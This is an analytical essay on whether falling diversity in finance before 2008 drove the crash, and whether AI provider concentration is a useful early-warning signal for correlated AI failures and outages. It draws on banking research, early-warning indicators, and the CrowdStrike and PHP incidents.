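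A boom can also produce high correlations without any imitation. Haldane plotted cumulative returns and didn't say whether he calculated the correlations from those running totals or from the changes between one period and the next. The two methods can give very different results. If two investments each gain 1% a month on average, with unrelated monthly swings of about 2%, their monthly returns have no correlation. But over four years their running totals will usually have a correlation above 0.9, because both go up.

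He also did not give the correlation for an earlier period. If it was already 0.9 in the 1990s, these sectors did not become less diverse before the crash.

The second set of figures does include an earlier period. Hedge funds follow different strategies, such as betting on falling share prices or on gaps between the prices of related securities. The average correlation between strategies rose from about zero around 2000 to about 0.35 by 2008. At zero, an investor could keep reducing risk by adding strategies, but at 0.35 even a very large number of strategies protects an investor only as well as three independent ones. This is a loss of diversity, but the series ends during the crisis, when nearly everything was falling at once, so some of the increase may be a result of the crash.

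*Measuring Risk in the Hedge Fund Sector*, which Adrian wrote at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, examined the increase in hedge fund correlations. The correlation between two funds is their covariance, which measures how much they move together in absolute terms, divided by a number that depends on how much each fund moves. It can therefore rise because the funds' separate movements shrink. If two funds share a monthly swing of 1% and each has its own unrelated swing of 3%, their correlation is 0.10. If the unrelated swings halve to 1.5%, the correlation rises to 0.31, although the shared swing is unchanged.

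According to Adrian, correlations between hedge funds' returns had risen by 2007 mainly because those returns had become less volatile. Before the 1998 hedge-fund crisis, in which Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, correlations had risen because covariances were high. He concluded that the environment in 2007 was different from that of 1998. It turned out to be more dangerous, though the trouble did not start in hedge funds. His finding still weakens the argument that funds were imitating one another, because a calm market will push correlations up even if no fund changes what it holds.

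The best evidence of growing similarity comes from a Bank of France paper, Bussière's *Commonality in hedge fund returns*. It found that hedge funds' returns moved increasingly together from 2003 until 2006, before the crash, mainly because more funds were exposed to shares in emerging markets. The funds that moved most closely with the rest later had negative returns during the crisis, and suffered disproportionately when markets became hard to trade in. Comparing many funds is more informative than comparing dates, because there was only one crash.

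But a fund that bought emerging-market shares would have lost money when they fell even if no other fund had bought them. To blame similarity, we would have to know how much further prices fell because so many funds were selling the same shares. The crisis also did not begin in emerging-market shares.

In May 2005 the ECB (2005) warned that hedge funds with highly correlated returns might all sell at once in a shock. However, it found that correlations between funds following the same strategy had generally not been very high over the previous eleven years.

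### A simulation in which banks copy the winner

In *Ecosystems perspective on financial networks*, Viegas, Takayasu and colleagues (2013) concluded from a simulation that reduced diversity was "an essential aspect" of the 2008 crash. Unlike historical records, a simulation can show what would have happened if banks had not imitated one another.

The model contains investors, banks and borrowers. The only real data it uses are American interest rates. In each simulated month from January 1973 to December 2011, investors place money with banks and banks lend it out. A bank's strategy consists of the return it aims to earn for shareholders and the share of profit it pays in bonuses. Banks that aim for higher returns tend to make riskier loans, which pay more and default more often. A bank goes bankrupt if its capital drops below 8% of its total funds.

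In the model, each bank has a 1% chance per year of copying the most profitable bank's target return and bonus ratio if these are higher than its own. Investors who earn less than a benchmark also raise the return they expect. The researchers ran the model about 900 times and counted a crisis whenever more than 2% of banks failed or needed help within a year. Most runs had one or two crises. When the researchers switched off both the copying and the investors' rising expectations, no run had a crisis.

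One simulation run had crises in 1981 and 2008. Before each crisis, one strategy had become the most common. Banks that followed the leading strategy made up 30% of the bankruptcies in the first crisis and 90% in the second. The leading strategy in 2008 was aggressive and had begun to spread in the mid-1990s, around the time the real subprime market started to grow.

Imitation makes the banks in this model riskier as well as more alike, because they copy only higher targets. The comparison runs remove both effects together, along with the investors' rising demands, so any of the three could be responsible for the simulated crises. Viegas and colleagues report neither of two experiments that would help to separate similarity from appetite for risk. One would let banks copy lower targets as readily as higher ones, so that they became alike without all becoming riskier. The other would have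 each bank raise its target by a random amount of its own, which would make the banks riskier but not more alike.

The 1981 crisis also shows that, even in this model, a banking system can have a crisis without diversity collapsing first. Seventy per cent of the banks that failed were not following the leading strategy, which was fairly conservative. Viegas and colleagues compare this crisis to the real savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which hit American lenders with varied profiles. The 90% figure for 2008 also needs to be compared with the share of all banks that followed the leading strategy by then. If that share was also 90%, those banks failed no more often than the rest.

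The match with history is less impressive than it looks because the researchers already knew the history. They took the 2% threshold from the average failure rate in the two real crises, and they described in detail a run in which the crises fell in the right years. A model like this shows that imitation could have contributed to the crash, but not that it did.

Outside the simulation, Viegas and colleagues point to the fall in the number of American banks from 13,976 in 1973 to 6,290 in 2011, a drop of 55%, or about 2% a year. But the number kept falling through long calm periods, and the 2011 figure comes after the crisis had closed hundreds of banks. The number of banks is also a poor measure of how similar they are, because a merger between two banks with identical loans lowers the count without changing the variety of lending.

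### Dutch loans and American funds

Two groups of researchers used detailed records from the period instead of a model. Dutch banks reported their larger exposures to one another every quarter from 1998 to 2008. In *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013) used these reports to make 44 quarterly maps of who owed money to whom, each covering about a hundred banks.

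The number of banks, the number of links between them and the density of the network are the obvious measures, and they stayed roughly the same, even in 2008. The researchers therefore compared each map with random networks to see which patterns were more common than expected by chance. They looked especially at pairs of banks that were each exposed to the other.

The first test compared the real network with random networks that had the same number of banks and links. Pairs of banks with links in both directions had long been more common than chance would produce, and most of that surplus vanished abruptly in 2008. The drop marks the crisis clearly but gives no advance warning of it.

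This comparison treats all banks as roughly equal, but in reality a few banks have many links and most have few. Two well-connected banks are quite likely to lend to each other by chance. The result changed when the researchers used random networks in which every bank kept its own number of lenders and borrowers. The number of pairs of banks that lent to each other was close to the expected number until the end of 2004. It fell below that number at the start of 2005, and the gap widened until the crisis. This finding alone doesn't show whether the pattern could have served as a warning at the time.

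The gradual change seems real, but it isn't a loss of diversity, because whether two banks lend to each other doesn't determine how similar their assets are. Squartini and colleagues suggest that in calm times banks came to see almost anyone as an acceptable partner, so they had less need to deal with partners they already knew. If so, banks became more complacent, which could happen without their becoming alike.

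A second network signal also dates from 2005, but the two signals are unrelated, and their shared date isn't evidence that diversity fell. *Cross-border Portfolio Investment Networks and Indicators for Financial Crises* (Joseph, Joseph and Chen, 2013) mapped which countries owned shares in which others and calculated how easily the network could split in two. The network became much more fragile at the start of 2005, but the fragility centred on Bahrain and Kuwait, neither of which was central to world finance. This measure also has nothing to do with similarity.

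Mutual funds, which pool the savings of ordinary investors, disclose what they own, so researchers can directly test how similar they are. Delpini, Battiston and colleagues (2018) compared American funds' portfolios from 2005 to 2010 in *The Network of U.S. Mutual Fund Investments*. They gave each pair of funds a similarity score, which is 1 if the two hold the same assets in the same proportions and 0 if they have no assets in common. They also calculated each fund's effective number of assets, using the same formula that gives the effective number of providers.

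Between the second quarters of 2007 and 2008, the average fund became 27% more diversified, and the average similarity between funds fell by 17%. Similarity had been falling since the start of the data. These funds seem to have grown more different while diversifying, both before and during the crash, whereas in Haldane's account diversifying made firms more alike.

This result is open to doubt because the number of different assets in the records rose nearly thirteenfold in that single year, from 12,482 to 158,894. A rise that large looks more like a change in what the database covered than real growth in what funds owned. If the database began to list many minor holdings that few funds had in common, the similarity score would fall even if no fund had bought or sold anything. Delpini and colleagues treat the rise as real growth, and note that another data source also shows an increase.

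The measured levels of overlap between funds' holdings are more reliable than the trend. In every quarter the researchers examined, holdings overlapped much more than they would have if each fund had picked its assets at random, and some pairs of funds were almost identical. The researchers then simulated a 50% fall in the price of one widely held asset. Investors withdrew money from the funds that owned it, those funds had to sell their other assets, and prices fell further. With the portfolios of mid-2006, the damage spread 8.8 times as fast as it did when the funds were equally diversified but held randomly chosen assets. Losses in this simulation can spread only through common holdings, so it can't show how important those holdings were compared with other routes, such as banks' heavy borrowing.

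### Cause, amplifier or by-product

Even if finance became more uniform before 2008, that uniformity may not have caused the crash, because the two could be connected in other ways.

If uniformity was a cause of the crash, a more varied financial system would have avoided it. No evidence from real markets comes close to showing this. The simulation by Viegas and colleagues comes closest, but it can't separate the effect of similarity from that of a growing appetite for risk. Even Haldane traced the crisis to too much credit, inflated prices and overconfidence, as in many earlier crises, and cited uniformity and complexity only to explain why the breakdown was so sudden and so large.

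It is much easier to believe that uniformity amplified the losses, making them larger or spreading them to more firms, than that it caused them. Haldane reckoned that the subprime losses were modest by the standards of global finance, so something must have magnified them. The hedge funds that moved most closely with the others did badly in the crisis, and in the mutual-fund simulation common holdings spread the damage several times faster. But Haldane's speech also describes other amplifiers, including banks hoarding cash, selling assets in a falling market and losing track of who owed what to whom. Nobody in this literature has worked out how much each contributed to the damage.

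Uniformity could also have been a by-product of the boom. When credit is cheap and money pours into investment funds, managers have to invest it somewhere, and many will buy whatever has been rising. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2005) linked changes in the correlations between hedge funds to massive inflows of money more than three and a half years before Lehman failed. On this view, the inflows made firms more alike and the system more fragile, and the similarity itself did little harm.

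Uniformity among banks may have been both a by-product of credit growth and an amplifier of losses, and the best policy depended on which role was larger. If uniformity mainly amplified losses, regulators could have limited the crash by keeping banks different. If it was mainly a by-product, that policy would have achieved little without a limit on credit. Uniformity could still have been a sign of danger in that case, but regulators would have done better to measure credit itself.

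### What is left of the third premise

The evidence that diversity fell before 2008 is strongest for hedge funds, whose returns moved increasingly together between 2003 and 2006, although part of that rise in correlation reflects a calm market. The available figures for mutual funds suggest the opposite. For banks, which matter most, the evidence is a persuasive description with very little measurement. Banks came to depend more on borrowing from financial markets, hold similar structured securities and manage risk with the same kind of model. But none of these works measures how alike individual banks were in, say, 1995 and again in 2006, and we would need that comparison to establish that banks lost diversity before the crash.

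Important parts of finance seem to have grown more alike before 2008, which probably made the crash worse. There is little support for the stronger claim that diversity fell across the whole financial system and that this caused the crash.

Even the reasonable version of the argument is about behavioural diversity, meaning what firms held and how they reacted, and has almost no bearing on market shares. The closest banking equivalent of provider diversity is the number and relative size of banks, which is the weakest part of the historical evidence because the number of American banks had been falling for decades. The 2008 precedent therefore supports watching whether AI models, and the firms that use them, are starting to behave alike, rather than watching providers' market shares.

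## What an early-warning signal has to show

The fourth premise is that people can recognize a loss of diversity as a warning in time to act. Even if finance did grow more uniform before 2008, a regulator who noticed this in 2005 would have had to judge whether it meant trouble, and whether the trouble was one year away or twenty.

An early-warning signal has to change before the failure. A dry summer makes a big forest fire possible but doesn't determine when it will start, so dryness is a structural vulnerability. The spark that starts the fire is a trigger. Smoke appears only when something is already burning, so it helps the fire brigade but comes too late for clearing a firebreak. The sudden drop in two-way lending among Dutch banks in 2008 was like smoke, because it appeared only when the failure was already under way.

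### The tests

Lead time is how long before a failure the signal appears. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (EWIs are early-warning indicators), Drehmann and Juselius (2012) call for at least a year and a half to two years. Regulators need that long because statistics arrive late, officials watch a trend before they respond, and banks then get a year to raise more capital. Drehmann and Juselius also consider a signal too early if it appears more than about five years ahead. Booms are popular, so a regulator who restrains lending for six years without visible benefit will lose support.

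The hit rate is the share of failures that the signal preceded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it appeared. Judging a signal requires both rates, since one that appears every year has a perfect hit rate.

It also matters whether the threshold, the value at which the indicator counts as a warning, was set before anyone looked at the outcomes. With hindsight, one can usually find a threshold that some measure crossed shortly before a known crisis. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) also requires the signal to be stable. A signal that keeps switching on and off is of little use to policymakers, who can't reverse course every quarter.

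### Why most flags are false alarms

An indicator can do well on these tests even if most of its warnings are false alarms. Suppose 5% of years precede a crisis, and an indicator flags 80% of those years and 20% of the rest. The table shows the results over 1,000 years.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No flag | 10 | 760 | 770 |

After a flag, the chance of a crisis is 17% (40 of 230 flagged years). About five flags in six are false alarms, because ordinary years are so common that the fifth of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the years before a crisis. After a year without a flag, the chance of a crisis is 1.3%.

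A 17% chance of a crisis can still be worth acting on. Drehmann and Juselius weigh the cost of a precaution against the crisis losses it would prevent on average. Without an indicator, the chance of a crisis is 5%, so a precaution that would halve the losses is worth taking if its yearly cost is less than 2.5% of the cost of a crisis. With the indicator, the limit is 8.7% in flagged years and 0.65% in the others. Precautions that cost less than 0.65% are worth taking every year and those that cost more than 8.7% are never worth taking, so the indicator changes the decision only for those in between.

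### The credit-to-GDP gap

The numbers in this example are close to the track record of a real indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. The gap is the total debt of a country's households and businesses, as a percentage of GDP, minus that percentage's long-run trend. If debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 points. A wide gap means borrowing has grown faster than the economy for some time. Since 2010, international rules have used the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital.

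In 2018, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann tested the gap in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. At a threshold of 9 points, the gap gave warning of 80% of 30 crises. The false-alarm rate was 25.7% of the hit rate, which implies a rate of about 21%.

The comparison with the worked example makes the gap look slightly better than it is. Aldasoro and colleagues counted a crisis as predicted if the gap crossed the threshold at any time in the three years before it, which is easier than flagging one particular year. The sample is also small. Predicting 24 of 30 crises is compatible with a true hit rate of about 61% to 92%, and even that range assumes the crises were independent. In a smaller sample that the researchers used to compare indicators, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the global crisis that began in 2007.

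In British data, a threshold of 9 points for the gap would have flagged the crises of 1991 and 2007, but it would also have given false alarms. A higher threshold would have avoided some of these, but one above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis.

The gap also gives little information about when a crisis will happen. It often signals a crisis five to seven years ahead, which the test counts as a false alarm even though the danger was real. In June 2017, the gap and a second indicator, the share of income spent on servicing debt, both flagged Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years.

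Combining indicators makes a flag more reliable. When Aldasoro and colleagues counted a flag from the debt-service indicator only if house prices had also boomed recently, it caught two-thirds of crises with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. In the worked example, those rates would raise the chance of a crisis after a flag from 17% to 31%.

Critics of the gap mostly object to the trend. While debt is rising, nobody can be sure how much of the rise is a boom and how much is a lasting change, and later data can change the estimate. Edge and Meisenzahl raised this problem in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (2011), soon after regulators adopted the gap. Using data for 43 countries, Quast found that each new quarter changes earlier estimates of the trend, which leads to capital decisions that are wrong in both direction and size. Measuring the change in the ratio over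 two years would avoid much of this problem. In *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, Drehmann and Yetman discuss a related objection by the econometrician James Hamilton, who argues that the usual way of calculating the trend creates patterns that are not in the data. Drehmann and Yetman still consider the gap useful for predicting crises.

A large boom can also pull the trend up so far that the gap stops working as a warning for years afterwards. Spain's gap was about 51 points below zero in mid-2017, so Spanish debt could have grown a great deal before the gap signalled danger again.

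### Slower recovery from small shocks

Setting a threshold for the credit gap took data from dozens of crises, and AI supply has no such history. Some researchers have looked for signals based on theory instead. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point, where it shifts abruptly into a different state.

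A computer server roughly illustrates how recovery slows near a limit. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and a brief fault leaves 1,000 requests waiting. If new requests arrive at 50 a second, the server clears the backlog in 20 seconds. If they arrive at 95 a second, it needs 200 seconds, and at 100 it never catches up. Someone who timed these recoveries could tell that the limit was close without having seen the service collapse.

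In most systems, researchers can't time single recoveries, so they look for traces of slow recovery in the data. In the standard model, a system returns to normal at a rate $\alpha$ while random shocks of size $\sigma$ push it away. The correlation between its state on one day and the next, and the variance of its state, are

$$e^{-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance becomes five times as large. If the shocks become 2.2 times as large instead, the variance also grows fivefold, but the correlation stays at 0.61. Rising variance alone therefore doesn't show that a tipping point is near.

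In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that the same statistical warning signs might appear in lakes, the climate and financial markets. Experiments on microbes and lakes have since supported the idea for living systems.

Markets seem to be different. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, 2016) examined three American and two European share indices. They removed the long-term trends from daily prices and tracked each statistic over the year before a crash. In the Dow Jones index, variance rose strongly before each of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but day-to-day correlation rose weakly or not at all. They concluded that growing shocks had probably caused the crashes, and that the market need not have been near a tipping point.

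Rising variance might still be a useful warning. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes in which the variance rose almost without interruption. Five came before the four big crashes, with at least one before each, four came before smaller crises, and seven came before no known crisis. But they were generous in matching episodes to the nearest recorded crisis, since one of the nine matches is an Israeli crisis of October 1983. By the dates they give, the lead time ranged from about two months to more than four years. They acknowledge that the signal can't be used to forecast when a crash will happen.

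Other researchers have tried more elaborate measures. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* looks for unstable patterns in how information passes through a network. Song and Li (2023), in *Unveiling Early Warning Signals of Systemic Risks in Banks*, object that several network studies, including the one on Dutch banks, describe their warning signs without quantifying them. Such a study cannot meet the requirement of a threshold set in advance.

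Critical slowing down might give warning that an AI provider is heading for an overload. For example, its service might take longer each month to recover from ordinary surges in demand. But a faulty update or a government order can stop a service that is running well. In simulations by Guttal and colleagues, a collapse caused by one large shock typically had no warning signs. Provider diversity doesn't measure speed of recovery, so this theory gives no reason to expect diversity to fall before a failure.

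### Windows, CrowdStrike and PHP

No AI failure has yet disrupted many industries for long. Older technologies that a few suppliers dominate offer the nearest thing to a test.

Microsoft Windows ran on more than 90% of desktop computers for over a decade from the late 1990s. Several worms spread widely in that time, including Blaster in 2003 and Conficker in 2008, with quiet years in between. An indicator that flagged any year in which one operating system had more than 90% of the market would have flagged all of those years, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both have been 100%. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, came after Windows had been losing share for years.

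On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Its software works deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed entire machines, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems.

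Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike had less than a fifth of the market for this kind of software, so a concentration index would not have singled it out as a danger to air travel. But its customers included many large organisations that other people rely on. The company had been gaining customers quickly, which fits the idea that concentration rises before a failure. However, a faulty McAfee update crashed Windows computers in much the same way in April 2010, before CrowdStrike existed.

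The most recent case is PHP, a free programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server. One flaw arose if a request used up its permitted memory at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been in the language for more than a decade.

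PHP's dominance slowly declined throughout that decade. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of server-side programming languages* (2026) puts its share of websites with a known language at 80.6% in January 2015 and 72.4% in January 2026. By July it had fallen to 70.8% (W3Techs, 2026). The effective number of languages, after scaling the shares to add up to 100%, rose from about 1.6 to 2.0 over the eleven years, so anyone watching for a loss of diversity would have been reassured.

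There were also more specific warnings. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Every proposed remedy had a drawback, such as breaking older software, and nobody could yet show a working attack. A small team that decided by consensus let the work stall. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported the cause that day. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17. The fixes came out four days later, ten weeks after the August reports and two years after the first signs. Few outsiders could have known about the 2024 signs or the August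 reports.

Accounts of the damage differ. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack among millions of attempts. Whittaker wrote a week later that the expected wave of mass break-ins had not arrived, though many servers still lacked the fix. By November 4 there was a new attack that "ravages servers", according to the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

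The clearest joint failure was partly deliberate. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and Constantin reported that Japanese banks went offline. Organisations with no connection to one another shut down services on the same day because they used the same software. Concentration also helped the defenders, who protected much of the web by giving the biggest hosting companies the fixes before releasing them publicly.

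Concentration was steady before Blaster, falling before WannaCry and the PHP flaws, and perhaps rising before the CrowdStrike failure. These cases show no pattern, though a weak one could easily fail to show up in so few. They are also well known because something went wrong, so a proper false-alarm rate would require a list of concentrated technologies that nobody writes about because they have kept working.

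### Size or timing

The outage formula helps explain why we learn so little from the direction of change. A loss of diversity raises the concentration index $H$ but not $q$, how often each provider fails, so it makes the next big failure larger but doesn't make it happen sooner.

That separation is not perfect. Attackers prefer widely used targets, so dominance may gradually make attacks more frequent. A sudden rush of customers can also strain a provider's servers, as seems to have happened to Claude in March 2026. But the useful warning then would have been server load, which can jump in days, whereas Menlo publishes its market shares once or twice a year.

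Provider diversity also does badly on the other tests. Nobody has fixed a threshold for it. The limit in the American merger guidelines, about 5.6 effective suppliers, would have flagged almost all of Menlo's series since 2023, much like the Windows flag that was always on. A rule based on change, such as a 25% fall within a year, would have flagged September 2026 on Menlo's spending figures but not on Ramp's counts of paying firms. OpenAI's long outage in June 2025 came when diversity was near its peak on Menlo's figures.

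Researchers need a record of failures to calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates, and that record will grow slowly for AI. The 30 crises used to test the credit gap came from dozens of countries with largely separate banking systems. The same few AI providers serve much of the world, so a serious failure at one of them would count as only one case, however many countries it affected. If the indicator had flagged that failure, its true hit rate could still be anything from about 3% to 100%.

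Researchers could collect more cases by counting milder events. Song and Li do this for Chinese banks, treating a sharp jump in the banks' share prices within a day as a crisis. AI outages that last a few hours are common enough for a similar test. That test would show whether low diversity predicts short outages, but a failure that lasts for weeks may have quite different causes.

Behavioural diversity might be a better warning signal than provider diversity. In preliminary work, Guttal and colleagues found that the share prices of most pairs of companies in the Dow Jones index became more correlated before the 2008 crash. That is only one crash, however. A rise in similarity among AI models would indicate how many models are likely to make a mistake together but, like a rise in concentration, it would not indicate when a case that exposes the mistake will come up.

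The level of provider diversity therefore helps indicate how large a failure could be, at least for failures that begin at a provider, and a fall in diversity means that this potential size has grown. Neither the level nor the fall gives much indication of when a failure will happen. Drehmann and Juselius point out that, where no reliable indicator exists, policymakers who fear crises more than the cost of regulation may prefer permanent protection, such as high capital requirements. The equivalent for AI would be to require important deployers to always keep a tested fallback, whichever way market shares are moving.

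## Where the comparison with finance holds and where it fails

Before 2008, the banks themselves grew more alike, whereas the worry about AI is that banks, hospitals and software firms have too few suppliers. Two banks that buy electricity from the same company do not lend more alike as a result, and two banks with different AI providers could still make the same loans. The fifth premise, that the lesson of 2008 carries over to AI supply, therefore needs a closer parallel than the banks.

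Financial firms also rely on suppliers, and a few companies dominate several of these markets. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Software vendors sell models that banks use to measure risk. Clearing houses stand between the buyer and seller of a contract and pay one side if the other defaults.

### Three agencies and thousands of securities

Rating agencies are the best parallel, because investors everywhere acted on judgements from very few companies. By the usual estimate, Moody's and Standard & Poor's each have about 40% of the ratings market and Fitch has about 15%. That gives an effective number of 2.9 agencies, compared with about 2.4 providers for American API spending in Menlo's latest figures.

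Investors in a security backed by thousands of mortgages could hardly inspect the loans, so they relied on the rating. The security came in slices, and the safest slice lost money only after defaults had wiped out the others. That slice's rating therefore depended on how likely very many loans were to default together.

Suppose a security holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest slice loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose house prices fall everywhere in one year out of twenty, and each loan has a 24% chance of default in that year and a 4% chance in other years. Each loan's average chance of default is still 5%, but the safest slice now has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing money.

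The rating agencies' models greatly underestimated shared risk. The mistake affected thousands of securities, so even investors who had spread their money across many lenders and states were exposed to it throughout their portfolios. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its top grade, in 2006. A second agency's rating helped little because the agencies used similar methods, just as a second AI model is a weak check on a similar one.

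The comparison with credit rating agencies supports the worry about shared mistakes much more than the worry about outages, since few people would have noticed if Moody's had closed for a day in 2006. The agencies also had a motive to be generous that AI providers mostly lack. The sellers of the securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more lenient agency, whereas a hospital that pays for an AI model wants it to be right.

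The rating agencies' market shares would not have been a warning either, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated the business for decades, in good years and bad. Before 2008, much more money came to depend on their opinion of one new kind of security. The growth of that dependence would have been a better warning than the number of agencies, and the same could be true of AI.

### Risk software and clearing houses

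Common risk models had a similar effect. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) estimate that the four largest suppliers of financial risk-management software have more than half of the market. They also point out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, so banks would react somewhat alike even if each wrote its own software. In a later policy note, they warn supervisors who use commercial AI tools against relying too much on the industry's assurances, as supervisors did with complex derivatives before the crisis.

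Clearing houses are a useful counterexample, because governments deliberately made finance more dependent on them. After 2008, the large economies agreed to move much of the trade in derivatives into clearing houses, because they preferred a few hubs that regulators could watch to a web of private contracts that nobody could see. Clearing houses collect collateral from their members every day and keep a fund to cover defaults. Their example suggests that a concentrated supplier can be acceptable if it holds large reserves and answers to a regulator. Few rules require AI providers to keep similar reserves, such as spare computing capacity for a rival's customers.

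### What a repair can undo

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They trace such threats to five sources:

- common exposures, when many institutions face the same risk
- lack of substitutability, when a critical service has very few suppliers
- interconnectedness, when institutions have a complex network of claims on one another
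- liquidity mismatch, when a firm owes money at short notice but holds assets it cannot sell quickly
- leverage, or heavy use of borrowed money

They study the use of AI inside finance, and they judge that the concentration of AI providers contributes to four of the five weaknesses. Whether AI supply itself has these weaknesses is a separate question.

The comparison with finance holds most clearly for common exposures. In 2008, banks in many countries held securities whose value depended on American house prices, much as a hospital and a bank may now depend on the same AI model.

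Recovery is usually much easier in AI than in finance. When a provider repairs a model that runs on its own servers, every customer gets the repaired version with the next request. Technicians do not have to visit thousands of machines, as they did after the faulty CrowdStrike update. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, correcting a mistake could make matters worse. Many funds could hold only highly rated securities, so when the rating agencies downgraded securities, the funds had to sell them.

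Repairing an AI model is that simple only if the harm stops when the fault is fixed. Suppose a shared model values houses 10% too high for six months, and banks lend on those valuations. After the provider fixes the model, the banks still hold six months of loans against overvalued houses, and they all find this out at about the same time. That would closely resemble what happened with the ratings. How hard it is to recover therefore depends on what deployers do with a model's answers, and can differ greatly between two deployers with the same provider.

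The system that delivers a repair to every customer can also deliver a flaw. An AI provider can change how thousands of firms' software behaves with one update, whereas no supplier could change every bank's holdings overnight. Providers can reduce this danger by sending an update to 1% of customers first, so that if it crashes their software, 10 firms out of 1,000 lose a few hours. But a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed in this trial, as the slow discovery of Claude's bugs in 2025 suggests. A deployer can protect itself for a while by asking for a version of the model that doesn't change, although providers eventually retire old versions.

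### Switching to another model, or to people

A company that lost its bank in 2008 could not easily borrow elsewhere, because other banks knew little about it and many were short of money too. That is why governments rescued the largest banks. A deployer also depends on arrangements that work with only one model, such as carefully tested instructions and a regulator's approval, and Cecchetti and colleagues expect the cost of changing provider to be significant. But when one AI provider fails, the others are normally still working and willing to take new customers.

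A bank is more fragile when depositors can move their money in seconds, because it has less time to find cash. AI deployers, by contrast, are safer when they can switch providers that quickly, as long as the other providers have room for their work. Regulators who worry about bank runs sometimes want to slow depositors down, but they should mostly want AI deployers to be able to switch faster.

The other fallback is people, and it may get weaker every year. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people who hand over more and more tasks to AI could lose skill and make worse decisions. They do not measure this, but there is some evidence from medicine. In 2025, researchers at four Polish centres reported on doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI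 was introduced. The study was not randomised and compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the drop.

Staff cuts could matter more than lost skills. If an AI tool lets two claims handlers do the work of ten, an insurer may keep only two. An outage then leaves it with a fifth of its former capacity, even if both remember how to do the job by hand. Written procedures also go out of date when nobody uses them.

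AI supply could become more dangerous than it looks from the outages so far, because firms may lose the ability to do the work manually. An outage that is a nuisance this year could stop the same firms completely in five years, even if the number of providers and how often they fail stay the same. Finance had a similar problem in 2008, when few people could value the securities without the ratings and models that had just proved wrong.

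### Why depositors run and deployers mostly do not

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and make loans that last for years. A bank that has to raise cash quickly must sell assets at a loss, and the loss falls on whoever has not yet withdrawn. Lehman Brothers had a similar problem because it borrowed much of its money overnight, and in September 2008 its lenders stopped renewing the loans.

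*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses a simple game to show why each person's fear can be reasonable. Fifty investors each own one share of a fund, and thirty of them may leave today and collect $1. For each $1 it pays out, the fund has to sell $1.25 of its assets. Suppose each share will be worth $1.40 if everyone waits. An investor who expects the others to wait should wait too. But if the other 29 who can leave today do so, the fund has to sell $36.25 of its $50 of assets. An investor who waited then gets only about 92 cents from what remains, and so should have left too, even though the fund's investments were sound.

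Unlike a bank depositor, a deployer has no reason to leave just because others are leaving. When customers leave an AI provider, its servers handle fewer requests, and service for the rest may even improve. The crowding happens at the rivals that the departing customers move to. AI supply is more stable than banking in this respect, because each departure makes the next one less attractive.

AI is at a disadvantage compared with finance if rival providers become overloaded. A central bank can stop a run on sound banks by lending them as much cash as their depositors want, because it can create money. Nobody can build data centres quickly enough to meet a sudden rise in demand for AI.

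Customers could also leave a provider because they doubt that it will survive. Something like a liquidity mismatch appears in the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the document an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it owes however little its customers use. Those customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, they had contractually promised about $10.8 billion of future revenue, about 2% of the cloud commitments.

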